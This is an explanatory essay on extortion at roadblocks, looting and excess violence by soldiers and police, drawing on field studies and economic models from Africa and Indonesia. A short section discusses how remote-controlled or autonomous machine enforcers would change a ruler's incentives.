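# Predation, looting and excess violence by soldiers and police, and what machine enforcers would change

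## Enforcers, rulers and private aims

An enforcer is a soldier, police officer, militia member or machine that applies force on a ruler's behalf. The ruler is the person or group at the top for whom the enforcer is supposed to act. Human enforcers often also use their weapons for their own ends, taking money from travellers, looting houses, raping people and settling old quarrels. A private aim is anything an enforcer wants from using force that the ruler did not ask for, such as money, sex, revenge or status. Predation means taking money, goods or services from civilians by force or threat. Excess violence is violence that goes beyond what the ruler wants in amount, kind or choice of victim.

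A truck driver named Yusuf described a small case of predation to the Nigerian newspaper Premium Times. He was driving from Anambra State to Abuja, and he normally gave soldiers at checkpoints 500 naira. In the Agatu area, a log with spikes lay across the road. A boy collecting money for the soldiers there refused 500 naira because they wanted 2,000 per truck. When Yusuf climbed down to move the log, the boy resisted, and armed soldiers came out and beat Yusuf and the other drivers with sticks and a gun butt.

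On the simplest reading, the soldiers were using the gun for their own ends. But their commander may have taken a share, and a government that pays its soldiers badly may be content to let truck drivers make up the difference. The 500 naira looks more like a toll than a robbery because drivers know the price in advance, yet Yusuf called the larger sum a bribe.

### The principal-agent problem

Economists call the ruler's difficulty here the principal-agent problem. The ruler (the principal) gives a task to the enforcer (the agent), who has his own aims and whose conduct the ruler cannot fully see. Both conditions are necessary. A soldier who wanted exactly what the ruler wanted would not need watching, and a ruler who saw everything could reward or punish each act as it deserved, so that the soldier's own aims would matter much less.

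The problem is sharper in armies, where *Rape as a Practice of War* (Wood 2018) calls it the "commander's dilemma". A commander needs people who can and will use violence, and then has to control them. They may prefer more violence than the commander does, or less, or different victims. The commander can recruit people who already share his aims, train the rest, punish offenders and set up channels for reporting what units are doing. These measures all take resources, and none works perfectly. The problem recurs down the chain of command, since a president cannot see everything the generals do, nor a colonel everything the soldiers do.

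*The Political Economy of Indirect Control*, by Padró i Miquel and Yared, presents a mathematical model in which a government relies on a local authority to prevent riots, crime or tax evasion. The government cannot see whether the authority chooses high or low effort. A large riot can break out even when effort is high, so the government cannot tell negligence from bad luck. Suppose, as an invented example, that riots break out in one month out of ten under a diligent police chief and in three months out of ten under a negligent one, and that the ruler thinks both kinds of chief equally likely. After a riot, the odds are three to one that the chief was negligent, so if the ruler dismisses the chief after every riot, about a quarter of those dismissed will have been diligent.

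In the model, the government still punishes agents, because an agent who never faced punishment would stop making an effort. Some of the punishment therefore falls on agents who did their job. The government also cannot bind itself to keep its promises, so a threat or reward influences an agent only if the government will still want to carry it out when the time comes.

Predation is also hard for a ruler to detect. Customs receipts may fall because of a bad harvest or because soldiers are taking the money first. The soldiers and their victims know, but the soldiers have reason to keep quiet and the victims may be afraid to complain. Even open complaints may not reach the top, or commanders may claim that they haven't. In February 2022, traders in South Sudan accused soldiers of taking money at illegal checkpoints on the road between Juba and Yei, and a business leader counted more than 20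 roadblocks on one part of it. An army spokesman replied that the allegation had not yet come to the command's attention (Emmanuel and Wote 2022, *Traders accuse SSPDF of extortion along Yei-Juba Road*). That may well have been true, but it would also have been a convenient thing to say.

### Ordered, tolerated and forbidden abuse

The spokesman's answer matters because responsibility depends on what commanders knew and did. Abuse is ordered when commanders command it, tolerated when they don't punish it, and forbidden when they punish it but it happens anyway. This division is close to the one in Wood's typology of wartime rape. If the army's code bans extortion but no officer ever enforces the ban, the extortion is tolerated. Commanders may tolerate an abuse without approving of it. Wood points out that they may be unable to stop it, or may decide not to because discipline would lose them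 effective fighters or the respect of the rest.

The definitions are clear enough but hard to apply from outside. A driver in Guiglo, in Côte d'Ivoire, told the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch that soldiers kept track of car numbers so that each car paid once a day, and did so openly, "as if they're authorized". They may have been, since one would expect careful records if a commander had ordered the collection. But soldiers acting for themselves also have a reason to keep records, because a driver who has to pay twice may choose another road.

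A traveller who hands money to a soldier at a roadblock in eastern Congo cannot tell whether the soldier is collecting it within the army's own system or outside it. *Roadblocks at the rhythm of the country* (Verweijen, Hoffmann and Muzalia, 2024) reports that regimental staffs organise the roadblocks, and that the soldiers on duty owe their superiors a fixed sum and keep whatever they collect above it. Yet in November 2021 the authorities in the same region arrested six soldiers on suspicion of extorting money from travellers at roadblocks, after complaints from people who used the road, according to AFP's *DRCongo soldiers arrested, jailed over extortion, murder* (2021). The six may have been collecting outside the system, or the authorities may have arrested them simply because the complaints had become too strong to ignore.

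Wood suggests looking at the record of punishment, which is probably the best single test, though it can mislead. In July 2026 four police officers in Abuja left their posts, set up their own checkpoint and made a motorist withdraw 53,000 naira, which they shared. The motorist turned out to be the chairman of Nigeria's anti-corruption commission. THISDAY's *Police Detain Four Officers over Extortion of ICPC Chairman in Abuja* (2026) quotes the city's police commissioner, who called the officers thieves and promised severe punishment. This looks like forbidden abuse, but allAfrica's *Nigerian Officers Arrested Over Extortion of Anti-Graft Chief* (2026) notes that the police began their operation after the chairman complained. An arrest on a powerful man's complaint is weak evidence of what happens when an ordinary driver complains. Ugwu's *Police detain inspector, two civil guards over extortion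 of motorist* (2026) reports that police extortion in Nigeria has continued despite dismissals. To classify this extortion, we would need to know what share of offenders the police punish, and so would have to count unreported offences.

Public bans are even weaker evidence. In July 2026 a ministerial committee in South Sudan ordered security agencies to stop intercepting trucks for money on the highway from Juba to the Ugandan border (Mapal 2026, *Security agencies ordered to stop collecting taxes from trucks on Juba–Nimule Highway*). In September the committee said it had cleared all but five checkpoints from that road (Atem 2026, *Economic Reform Committee removes illegal checkpoints along Juba–Nimule Highway*). By the end of November truckers were again complaining of illegal charges on the country's main highways and planning a strike (Lasuba 2026, *SSRA pledges to address illegal road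 charges as truckers threaten strike*). The government may lack the power to enforce its orders. It may also care less about enforcing them than about having issued them. An earlier article from the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS), *Checkpoint 'taxes' make South Sudan one of the most expensive places*, leans towards the second view and describes letting the security services collect money as "a cheap way of buying loyalty".

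Some rulers deliberately blur the line between ordering abuse and tolerating it. Wood explains that a superior can encourage an abuse in words vague enough that the subordinate can claim to have followed orders and the superior can claim to have given none. Other rulers are vague but speak openly. In the 1970s, when an economic crisis left the Congolese ruler Mobutu Sese Seko unable to pay state agents properly, he urged them to fend for themselves. According to Verweijen and her co-authors, officials turned to extracting money from citizens. Mobutu's advice named no victim or sum, so it was less than an order, but it did more than tolerate the abuse.

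### The ruler's balance

Why would a ruler who could stop an abuse let it go on? The reasons for and against can go into one inequality. Tolerating abuse pays the ruler when

W + F + L > R + I + p × C

The gains are on the left side. W is what the ruler saves on pay and supervision, measured against the wage needed to keep an enforcer honest. In South Sudan, according to DIIS, a soldier's monthly salary, fixed in 2011, had fallen in value from about US$200 to US$3, while one soldier could collect US$25 on a good day at a checkpoint. Restoring the old salary would have cost the government almost US$200 a month for every soldier, and traders were paying instead. F is the fear that abuse produces, counted only so far as it makes people obey. Soldiers who rob the ruler's supporters as readily as his opponents frighten everyone but give nobody a reason to support him. L is the loyalty of enforcers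 who live off abuse, since they depend on the ruler who permits it and may expect worse from a successor.

The terms on the right are the costs. R is lost revenue, including the money soldiers pocket and the revenue from trade that never takes place. *Public link illegal checkpoints extortion to non-payment of armed forces* (Lasuba, 2024) reported that more than 3,000 trucks stood at South Sudan's border when regional truckers stopped work over illegal checkpoints in late 2024, and the government collects no customs duty on trucks that do not cross. I is lost information. Civilians who avoid soldiers do not warn them about rebels, and officers who share in the takings have reason to falsify their reports. The last term is the expected cost of revolt, where p is how much the abuse raises the probability of a revolt and C is what a revolt would cost the ruler. The increase in probability comes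 from backlash, a rise in opposition in response to an abuse, whether people protest, refuse to cooperate or join an armed group.

In an invented example, tolerating abuse saves a ruler 12 million dollars a year in wages and brings benefits worth 3 million from fear and 4 million from loyalty, for a total of 19 million. It also costs the ruler 8 million in lost revenue and 3 million in lost information. If a revolt would cost 300 million and the abuse raises the annual probability of one by two percentage points, that adds an expected cost of 6 million. The costs then total 17 million, so tolerance pays. If the increase is three points instead, the costs total 20 million and tolerance no longer pays. The decision therefore depends on a difference of one percentage point in the probability of a rare event, which no ruler can estimate with anything like that precision.

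Rulers probably tend to tolerate more abuse than is good for them, because they may count only what they can see. The wages they save appear in the budget, but the principal-agent problem hides most of the drawbacks: money that never arrived, warnings that nobody gave, and anger that people kept to themselves. The terms also affect one another. Fear may keep p down for a time, but it also makes p harder to judge because it silences people.

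Widespread abuse does not show that the inequality holds for the ruler, because it may hold only for somebody lower down. A colonel who takes a cut from ten roadblocks profits at once, while the risk of revolt falls mainly on the president, so the colonel can have good reason to protect a practice that is slowly ruining the government. The inequality is also not a measure of right and wrong, since the suffering of victims enters it only where that suffering ends up harming the ruler.

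### Which terms a machine would change

A machine enforcer is a drone, robot or fixed weapon that applies force. It is remote-controlled if a person decides each use of force, and autonomous if software selects the target and applies force. A drone that flies itself to a crowd is still remote-controlled if an operator decides whether it fires.

The case for such machines rests on the claim that a machine has no private aims. If that is right, W and L drop out of the inequality. A ruler saves no wages by letting a drone rob travellers, because the drone has no use for the money and its makers and mechanics will still want to be paid in full. A machine also needs no share of the spoils to stay loyal, although the people who run it might. On the other side, R should shrink, since a drone above a highway takes no banknotes from drivers. Part of I should shrink too, because cameras and logs can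 record every shot. That would narrow the gap between what enforcers do and what the ruler knows, though it would not make civilians more willing to talk.

Once wages, loyalty and lost revenue are gone, fear and the risk of revolt remain. In the invented example, the gain from fear is then 3 million and the costs are 9 million, so the ruler clearly benefits from less violence. But this assumes that the ruler knows roughly what p is and can reduce the force. A soldier who sees that he is aiming at a frightened family can hold his fire without asking anyone, whereas every machine with the same wrong setting will keep applying it until somebody notices and changes it.

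Remote-controlled and autonomous weapons also differ in who can use them for private aims. The operator of a remote-controlled weapon cannot take a driver's money, but can still target a personal enemy on the screen. An autonomous weapon has no operator to do this, but whoever writes its list of targets can.

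## Extortion at checkpoints and roadblocks

Extortion at a roadblock works through delay. A driver held at a barrier all day loses a day's earnings and perhaps a perishable cargo, so he will pay up to that amount to get through. The soldier loses almost nothing by lifting the barrier, so almost any payment smaller than the driver's loss leaves both better off than a day of waiting. Whoever can wait more easily gets the better price.

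Blocking a road also takes less effort than looting or carrying off bulky goods. Schouten, Craze and colleagues (2026) point out in *Wars over checkpoints* that armed men too weak to hold a mine can still tax its output further along the road. They argue that in many conflicts roadblocks exist mainly to raise money, with security as a secondary purpose or a pretext.

In *On the Governance of Corrupt Exchange*, Amani Lameke, Malukisa Nkuku and colleagues (2023) measured what minibus drivers in Kinshasa, Democratic Republic of the Congo, pay under the threat of delay. Observers riding in the minibuses recorded 2,423 dealings with the traffic police. In 84 per cent of these, the driver paid a fixed toll of 500 Congolese francs, less than a US dollar, and the exchange took under 40 seconds on average. Only 2.7 per cent involved a negotiated bribe, but those negotiations lasted seven minutes on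 average and sometimes an hour, and the largest bribe was US$27. The fixed toll was available only to drivers the officers on a line already knew. A newcomer first had to "buy the land", as drivers put it, by arguing at length and paying a large sum.

The researchers then assigned drivers, on randomly chosen days, to lines where they had no such ties. When the change lasted only one day, a driver's earnings after fuel and repairs fell from US$24 to US$9, unless the researchers had arranged for a senior officer to protect him. Drivers without this protection earned less even though they paid about half as much in bribes as usual, because they accepted lower fares and took fewer passengers. They apparently did so because waiting at an intersection would have given the police time to stop them. The threat of delay therefore cost them a good deal of money that the police never received.

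### A chain of independent posts

Most roads have more than one post, and the total toll depends on whether the posts act together. In an invented example, the number of truck trips on a road each week is 100 minus the total toll. If one owner controls the whole road, he earns the most by charging 50, which brings in 2,500 a week from 50 trips. A toll of 40 or 60 would bring in 2,400.

Now suppose that four independent posts share the road. If three of them charge 20 each, the number of trips is 40 minus whatever the fourth charges. The fourth post earns the most by charging 20, which brings it 20 trips and 400 in income, while a toll of 10 or 30 would bring only 300. All four are in the same position, so each charges 20 and the trucker pays 80. Only 20 trips take place, and the posts together earn 1,600, which is 900 less than the single owner earned. The men at each post consider the trips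 they lose by raising their own toll, but ignore the income the other posts lose.

| Independent posts | Toll at each post | Total toll | Trips | Income of all posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 33 | 67 | 33 | 2,222 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 1,600 |

Removing two of the four posts lowers a trucker's total payment from 80 to only 67, rather than to 40, because the two remaining posts each raise their charge from 20 to 33. If one commander ran all the posts, removing two would not change the total. He would charge 12.50 at each of four posts or 25 at each of two, and the trucker would pay 50 either way.

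The four posts could each earn 625 by agreeing to charge 12.50. But if three keep to the agreement, the fourth can raise its toll to 31.25 and earn about 977, which cuts the others' income to about 391 each. The agreement therefore needs somebody who can punish cheats. Even within an army hierarchy, the men at each post can still have a reason to charge too much, as they do under the fixed-sum system at eastern Congo's army roadblocks.

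### Fewer posts and higher tolls in Aceh

Olken and Barron (2009), in *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, tested this reasoning on two roads from the Indonesian province of Aceh, at the northern tip of Sumatra, to the city of Medan in neighbouring North Sumatra. Between November 2005 and July 2006, their surveyors rode in trucks on 304 trips and recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments. Drivers usually travel with an assistant, so the surveyors did not stand out. Direct observation mattered because drivers interviewed after their trips reported more than twice as much in bribes as the surveyors saw. The observed bribes came to about US$40 a trip, or 13 per cent of the trip's cost, which was more than the driver and his assistant earned.

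At most stops, the driver offered 5,000 to 10,000 rupiah (roughly US$0.55 to US$1.10) or a packet or two of cigarettes, and in 87 per cent of cases the officer took it without discussion. Officers mentioned a specific offence in only 21 of 5,387 transactions. A driver who refused risked a beating, a long wait, or a ticket that would mean several days in court.

The natural experiment came from a peace agreement in August 2005 between the Indonesian government and separatist rebels, which ended a 30-year civil war. By January 2006 the government had withdrawn more than 31,000 of its 55,000 soldiers and police from Aceh. On the road from Meulaboh, on Aceh's west coast, the number of posts inside Aceh fell from about 31 at the start of the study to between two and three at the end. North Sumatra kept its soldiers and police, and the number of posts on its part of the road stayed at about 12.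 For each 1 per cent fall in the number of posts on the whole route, the average payment at a North Sumatran post rose by roughly 0.5 to 0.8 per cent.

Recovery from the December 2004 tsunami might also have raised what truckers on this road could pay. Olken and Barron therefore compared this road with the one from Banda Aceh, where most of the posts had gone before the study began, and followed districts of Aceh as troops left them at different times. Both comparisons gave similar results, so tolls probably do respond to the number of posts.

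It is less certain that the posts set their tolls independently. A single commander would have replaced the lost income by raising tolls 1 per cent for every 1 per cent of posts that closed, and most of the estimates are too imprecise to exclude this. The two cases are hard to tell apart when there are many posts. If the invented example had 40 posts instead of four, independent posts would raise their tolls by almost as much as a single commander would. Evidence from single districts is more helpful, because total payments in a district fell when posts there closed. That would not have happened if a district commander had been adjusting tolls to keep the total constant.

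The number of posts fell by 80 per cent, but payments fell by only 51 per cent. Olken and Barron calculate that higher tolls cancelled about 36 per cent of what truckers would otherwise have saved. The exact share is doubtful because the original number of posts comes from interviews, and drivers often could not remember how many they had passed.

The example also wrongly predicts that 40 independent posts would charge a total toll so high that almost nobody would travel. Trucks kept running on the Meulaboh road, and the average post took less than a dollar. Olken and Barron suggest that officers may hold back because greater extortion might provoke the government into closing all the posts, but they admit that the small size of the payments remains a puzzle.

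### What makes one driver pay more than another

A driver near the end of his journey has more to lose than one who has just set out. Economists use the term "hold-up problem" for situations like this, in which one party can demand more once the other has spent time and money he cannot recover. Suppose a cargo is worth 100 on arrival and nothing otherwise, and the officer at each of two posts can bargain for a tenth of what the driver still stands to gain. The second officer takes 10. The driver expects to lose that 10 when he stops at the first post, so only 90 is left to bargain over there, and the first officer takes 9.

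On the Meulaboh road, payments rose by about 16 per cent between the first post and the last. The surveyors travelled in both directions, so Olken and Barron could compare payments at the same post early and late in a journey. The rise therefore does not simply reflect greedier officers near Medan. They found no clear pattern on the Banda Aceh road, perhaps because officers there cannot tell how far a truck is going, since its destination may be one of the cities along the way. Bargaining strength also mattered. Drivers paid about 17 per cent more when the officer had a gun in view, and about 5 per cent more for each additional officer at the post.

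Olsson, Eriksson Baaz and Martinsson (2016), in *Tolling on the River*, found hold-up on the Congo River as well. Boats carry maize and manioc downstream to Kinshasa past ten stations, where more than 20 government agencies charge them. The researchers approached 137 boat operators in Kinshasa's ports in 2015 and found that tolls averaged US$624 a journey, almost 14 per cent of variable costs. The later published version gives about 18 separate payments per journey, according to a summary quoted on Opalo's blog. Tolls tended to rise as boats came closer to Kinshasa, except that agencies the government had explicitly forbidden to charge boats took more upstream. Olsson and colleagues had predicted this exception, reasoning that an official who fears punishment is in a weaker position close to the seat of government.

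Officers also charge drivers according to what they seem able to afford, which economists call price discrimination. In Aceh, trucks with valuable cargo paid more and trucks over about 12 years old paid less. On the Congo River, the value of the cargo mattered much more than the boat operator's personal characteristics. At the Gebang weigh station in North Sumatra, officials offered a choice of tariffs. Before leaving Medan, a driver could buy a dated coupon from a criminal organisation for about US$16, and then pay only US$5.50 at the station however overloaded his truck was. Without a coupon, he paid more for each extra ton. The coupon was worth buying for trucks more than about 16 tons overweight, so the discount went to the trucks that do the most damage to the road.

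### When commanders organise the extortion

In the toll example, truckers are better off with one owner than with four. Olken and Barron found that truckers on the road between Jakarta and Bandung mostly made monthly payments to police officials and criminal groups and paid little at checkpoints. This may be similar to having one owner. But research on Kinshasa's traffic police shows that a commander can also add to the harm.

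Sánchez de la Sierra, Titeca and colleagues (2024), in *The Real State*, found that the agency's revenue was five times what it raised from fines. The details come from an earlier draft (Sanchez de la Sierra, Titeca and colleagues, 2022). The researchers spent three years building contacts and worked with 160 people, including some inside the police, to record what went on in 2015. Their data include 13,254 encounters between officers and drivers at intersections, 3,345 between drivers and commanders inside police stations, and 2,997 hourly observations of traffic. The officers did not know anybody was recording them.

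The extortion depended on quotas. Each day the commander of a police station told each team of officers how many drivers to bring in, 18 to 19 on average, and the team usually came close. At the station the commander threatened each driver with a charge, sometimes on forged evidence. About 11 of the drivers paid a bribe the same day, and fewer than two paid a fine. The average bribe was about US$20 and the average fine about US$46, so even an innocent driver might find it cheaper to pay the bribe. Drivers who could telephone a high-ranking "protector" paid less, and taxi drivers, who seldom had one, paid most. In an average month a station took about US$3,000 in fines and US$12,100 in bribes. Drivers paid nearly two-thirds of the bribes at the station and the rest on the street.

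People in the trade gave the researchers several reasons why officers took drivers to a police station instead of collecting the money on the spot. Many drivers did not carry enough cash. Owners of buses and taxis would not take a driver's word that he had paid a bribe, so the police summoned the owner to negotiate. An officer who took large sums on the street also risked arrest by other authorities.

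To measure how the quotas affected traffic, the researchers asked commanders to cut a team's quota by at least half on randomly chosen days. They compensated the commanders for the lost income, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. Traffic ran better on those days. Under the normal quotas, officers left their intersections to escort drivers, especially in rush hour, and tried to stop more vehicles in the middle of traffic. The 2022 draft attributes 65 per cent of the traffic jams and almost all the accidents at these intersections to the quotas. A later summary, *Kinshasa traffic extortion scheme generates more money than fines*, attributes about 40 per cent of the jams to them, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

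Quotas also seem to have produced false accusations. When a quota rose by one driver, accusations that no third party could check, such as dangerous driving, increased six times as much as those that one could, such as driving without a licence. Accusations that nobody can check may be true, but the observers on the street also described more accusations as false when quotas were higher. If the police arrest careful and careless drivers alike, drivers have less reason to obey the traffic code.

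When quotas fell, officers did not make up the difference by taking more bribes on the street, and total bribes fell. This suggests that the commanders were creating extortion that would not otherwise have happened, rather than taking a share of what their officers would have collected anyway. The single owner in the toll example keeps his price down because he loses money on every lost trip, but a Kinshasa commander has no such reason to hold back, since he loses nothing when his quota leaves a bus stuck in traffic.

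### Rebels who issue receipts

Some rebel groups come closer to the single owner. Schouten and colleagues claim that rebels can run checkpoints more predictably than states do. Their examples are al-Shabaab in Somalia, the Taliban before they took power in Afghanistan, and M23, a rebel group in eastern Congo. These groups give a trucker a receipt at the first post, which he shows to pass later ones. On government-held stretches he has to haggle at one improvised roadblock after another. Truckers and traders strongly prefer the receipt system, so the rebels attract traffic to their roads and may win the support of wealthy merchants.

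The claim holds only where rebel commanders can make their men at the roadside keep to the tariff and where the route is busy, because long-distance trade depends on paperwork and fixed prices in a way that smuggling along forest paths does not. The evidence also comes only from cases known to researchers who met at a workshop in 2025, and nobody has yet compared rebel and government tolls on otherwise similar roads. Groups that hold a busy border road are usually strong and well organised, so one would expect them to compare well with badly paid soldiers. Such control is also rare. In eastern Congo and Somalia, groups that tried to centralise the tolls have had to share the roads with rivals, and passage has remained costly.

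### Who finally bears the toll

Schouten and colleagues argue that truckers rarely bear the cost of the tolls they pay. Traders add the toll to the price in the city or subtract it from what they pay the farmer. Suppose a bag of sorghum sells in the city for 40 and costs 10 to transport, so the farmer can get up to 30. Soldiers then start to collect 8 per bag along the road. If the city can import sorghum at 40, the trader cannot raise his price and the farmer gets 22. If the city has no other supply, its residents may pay 48.

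South Sudan seems to be in the first position. Schouten and colleagues describe surplus sorghum rotting in the north of the country while Juba, the capital, imports sorghum from Uganda, because the northern crop has to pass too many checkpoints. They also report that tolls in Somalia pushed farmers into producing sesame, lemons and charcoal, which are valuable enough for their weight to cover the tolls.

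The argument works best for tolls that everybody expects. Trucking firms in Aceh gave drivers a fixed sum for the expenses of each trip and let them keep what was left, so when a soldier demanded an extra dollar, the driver himself lost it. Expected tolls may be politically safer for a ruler than open robbery, because a farmer who gets a poor price for his crop deals with a trader and may never see the soldier whose toll lowered it.

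### Why roadblocks outlast bans

In June 2014, after lobbying by boat operators, nine Congolese ministers signed a decree that made 38 of the 59 known river charges illegal. The decree had little effect. Olsson and colleagues found in 2015 that agencies that no longer had the right to charge anything accounted for 79 per cent of the charges in their sample. Most of the river posts date from the war of 1998 to 2003, when the army stationed marines along the river. Other agencies later joined them. The number of posts on the route from Oshwe to Kinshasa had risen from one in Mobutu's time to seven. An article on a London School of Economics blog reports that boat operators saw the navy's charges as relatively legitimate but completely rejected a provincial tax on farm produce.

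Such systems sometimes end. The Rhine once had 79 toll stations. Trade on the river grew greatly after the German states abolished the tolls in the 1830s as part of their customs union.

In 2017, a team from DIIS and two other organisations mapped almost 800 roadblocks on land in the eastern Congolese provinces of North and South Kivu, according to LandLinks, a website on land rights. *Congo's roadblock problem*, published by DIIS, reports that the team found 110 in 2023 in two territories of North Kivu, Masisi and Walikale, down from 134 in an earlier count. Given what happened in Aceh, truckers' payments may not have fallen in proportion to this modest drop.

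A government may also have reasons to keep the posts. Schouten and colleagues describe roadblocks in eastern Congo as a way to bind militias to the army, and report that South Sudan's leaders give profitable posts to loyal generals. A ruler who closes such posts without replacing the income may turn armed men against him. Higher pay may not reduce extortion either, since bribes on Ghana's roads went up after a police pay rise.

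Nigeria's government is the latest to try a ban. On 1 December 2026 its police chief, Olatunji Disu, ordered commanders in every state to withdraw officers attached to unions, associations and other private groups that put up illegal roadblocks and collect levies, according to allAfrica's *Police Boss Orders Officers to Stop Illegal Roadblocks, Extortion* (2026). The order amounts to an admission that police officers had been protecting the collectors. Six years earlier, abuses by one police unit had set off mass protests. At the ban's launch, an official said that a trader taking cattle from Yobe State in the north-east to Lagos had to pass more than 23 roadblocks, allAfrica's *FG Bans Illegal Revenue Collection On Nigerian Roads* (2026) reports.

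Disu had given similar instructions before, and the police commissioner of Rivers State cited them in June 2026 when he ordered the removal of all unauthorised police roadblocks there (NigerianEye, *Rivers CP Orders Removal of Illegal Police Roadblocks*, 2026). A new order less than six months later suggests that the earlier instructions had not solved the problem. The December order also covers only private groups and the police who guard them. The men who beat Yusuf and the other drivers near Agatu were soldiers, whom a police chief does not command. The defence minister, Christopher Musa, has called for checkpoint reforms too (Nwafor, *Musa seeks reforms of highway checkpoints, backs removal of illegal roadblocks*, 2026). If the unions' posts close before those reforms reach the army, the evidence from Aceh suggests that soldiers on the same roads will charge more.

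## Looting as pay for troops

A ruler who cannot pay his troops may let them loot, even though one would expect him to prefer roadblocks. A soldier at a roadblock takes part of a cargo's value and hopes the truck will come back next week, since a trader who stays in business can pay again. A looter takes the whole cargo, and perhaps the truck, and has no reason to care whether the owner ever trades again.

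Suppose a ruler owes each of 10,000 soldiers US$50 a month but can raise only US$20. Nobody will lend him money against next year's taxes, so he lets the soldiers take the rest from civilians, which saves him US$300,000 a month. The civilians lose more than the soldiers gain, because stolen goods sell cheaply. A soldier who gets US$30 for a looted sewing machine may have put a tailor out of work.

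The ruler may hope to attract recruits as well as save money, if plunder offers poor men more than they can earn at home. He may also hope that units will stay loyal to the commander who shares out the spoils, but this works only if the commander controls them. Lidow (2008), in *Feeding Civil War*, argues that rebel leaders can control their subordinates when they manage the group's resources themselves. A soldier who loots for himself needs only his commander's permission, which another commander could also give.

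A ruler may tolerate looting as part of such a bargain or because he can't stop his soldiers. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether he had other troops able to stop the looters, and what he did with them.

### Roving and stationary bandits

In the 1920s the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed the people of his territory heavily, yet most of them apparently preferred him to White Wolf, a roving bandit whose army Feng had defeated. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) tries to explain why. A roving bandit takes all he can carry because he will not be there for the next harvest. A stationary bandit such as Feng does better by taking only part, since people who can keep the rest will go on producing. He also has reason to stop others from robbing or killing his taxpayers, and to spend money on anything that raises their income enough for the extra tax to cover it.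 If he takes a third of all income in tax, he gains by spending another dollar whenever it adds more than three dollars to the country's income.

Olson assumes that the bandit wants as much revenue as possible, that nobody else steals in his territory, and that he expects to stay for a long time. Suppose a mill is worth 100 and yields 10 a year in tax. Leaving interest aside, a ruler who expects to last 20 years will collect 200 by leaving the mill alone. One who expects to last three years will collect only 30, so he does better by seizing it. Olson concludes that a ruler with no reason to think about the future behaves like a roving bandit. His subjects know this, and no court can hold him to a promise of restraint, so they may invest little even while he behaves well.

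A ruler who lets his troops loot gives up his monopoly of theft, and the troops become roving bandits inside his own territory. Olson's reasoning about lobbies suggests how much damage this can do. A group that receives one-hundredth of a country's income also bears one-hundredth of any fall in it, so it gains by taking more until each extra dollar it takes costs the country a hundred. The same reasoning applies to soldiers. A battalion usually has a far smaller stake in the country than one-hundredth, and if it is about to move on, it has almost no stake in the town it is looting.

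Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximising firm, and names Stalin and Mao as rulers who did not fit. Olson allows for rulers who want military power and prestige, but in his theory they still need revenue to pay for them. He leaves out rulers who fear their own officers more than poverty and would accept less revenue in return for a weaker army.

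### How raiding can make soldiers cheaper

In *Looting and conflict between ethnoregional groups* (2002), the economist Jean-Paul Azam models two warlords who fight each other and pay their soldiers partly with loot from the other side's civilians, because they cannot borrow enough to pay them in cash. A farmer who has been robbed has less to lose by leaving his fields, so he is more willing to join the army and rob the other side. Looting by one army therefore encourages looting by the other, and both loot to excess. The model assumes that each warlord taxes his own people in an orderly way.

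Many armies rob their own side too, and Azam (2004), in *On Thugs and Heroes*, offers a reason. Everyone in this second model is identical and can choose between farming and soldiering. Soldiers can desert, so the warlord has to offer them at least what they would earn as farmers. Each farmer produces one unit of output, q is the chance that the warlord's own soldiers raid him, and δ is the amount they take. The lowest wage, w, for which anybody will serve is then

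w = 1 − qδ

If soldiers raid half the farms and take 40 per cent of the output each time, the wage falls from 1 to 0.8. The warlord gets the loot and also pays every soldier a fifth less. But each raider is a man who could have been growing food, so raiding pays only if the warlord cares little enough about his people's welfare. Azam measures his self-interest, θ, on a scale from 0, for a warlord who values his people's welfare fully, to 1, for one who values only his own profit. The warlord raids when, approximately,

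θ > (1 − f) / 2δ

where f is the share of the people who would be fighting if he did. If a fifth of them would be fighting and raiders take 80 per cent of a farmer's output, he raids when θ is above 0.5. If raiders take only 40 per cent, the threshold rises to 1, and even a completely selfish warlord gains nothing by raiding.

More raiding lowers raiders' wages, which makes further raiding cheaper, so the warlord in the model raids either no farms or all of them. If he raids them all, he employs as many raiders as there are farmers. No real country fits this pattern. The model leaves out flight and revolt, which might make a warlord stop before raiding every farm. It also assumes that he gets all the loot and has complete control over who raids, whereas soldiers whose government has left them to fend for themselves keep what they take.

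Still, the model shows that looting can fill an army without making soldiers rich, by making civilian life worse. The model also implies that humanitarian aid can discourage raids, though one might expect aid to encourage them by sparing the warlord's conscience. If relief agencies replace part of what a farmer loses, raids do less to push down wages, so the warlord has less reason to order them. This assumes that the soldiers do not take the aid as well.

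Armies also attack civilians for reasons other than loot. In *Violence Against Civilians in Civil Wars* (2002), Azam and Anke Hoeffler consider the possibility that soldiers terrorise civilians to drive them away, so that the enemy loses their support and can no longer hide among them. If a ruler allows looting because he cannot pay wages, more money should lead him to allow less of it, but a ruler who wants to empty the countryside can use the money for more raids.

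### Did plunder attract recruits in Sierra Leone?

Plunder may attract the wrong recruits, and a commander cannot see which volunteers care about the cause. According to Jeremy Weinstein's *Resources and the Information Problem in Rebel Recruitment* (2005), rebel leaders who can offer quick rewards attract many opportunists with little commitment to the group's long-term aims. Leaders without such wealth have to rely on social ties and on promises about what will follow victory. Opportunists stay away because these promises don't appeal to them.

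In *Handling and Manhandling Civilians in Civil War*, Humphreys and Weinstein (2006) tested whether units recruited with material rewards treated civilians worse. In 2003, just over a year after Sierra Leone's civil war ended, their teams interviewed 1,043 former fighters from five factions, including the government army, a pro-government militia and the main rebel group, the Revolutionary United Front. The fighters described how their unit obtained food and whether a man who robbed, raped or mutilated a civilian could expect punishment. Humphreys and Weinstein grouped the answers by faction, place and period, and gave each group an abuse score.

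Units whose members had been promised money or diamonds were more abusive. An increase of one standard deviation in such promises was associated with an increase of about one standard deviation in abuse. The link was weaker when the researchers controlled for other features of the units, but it remained statistically significant in six of their eight versions of the analysis. It also held within factions, mainly the Revolutionary United Front, so it does not merely reflect a difference between rebels and militia.

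Weak discipline had an even stronger link with abuse, but the way the two were measured makes this finding less impressive. The discipline score records whether fighters expected punishment for offences such as stealing from or raping members of their own unit. The abuse score partly records whether they expected punishment for the same acts against civilians, so one lax commander could account for both answers.

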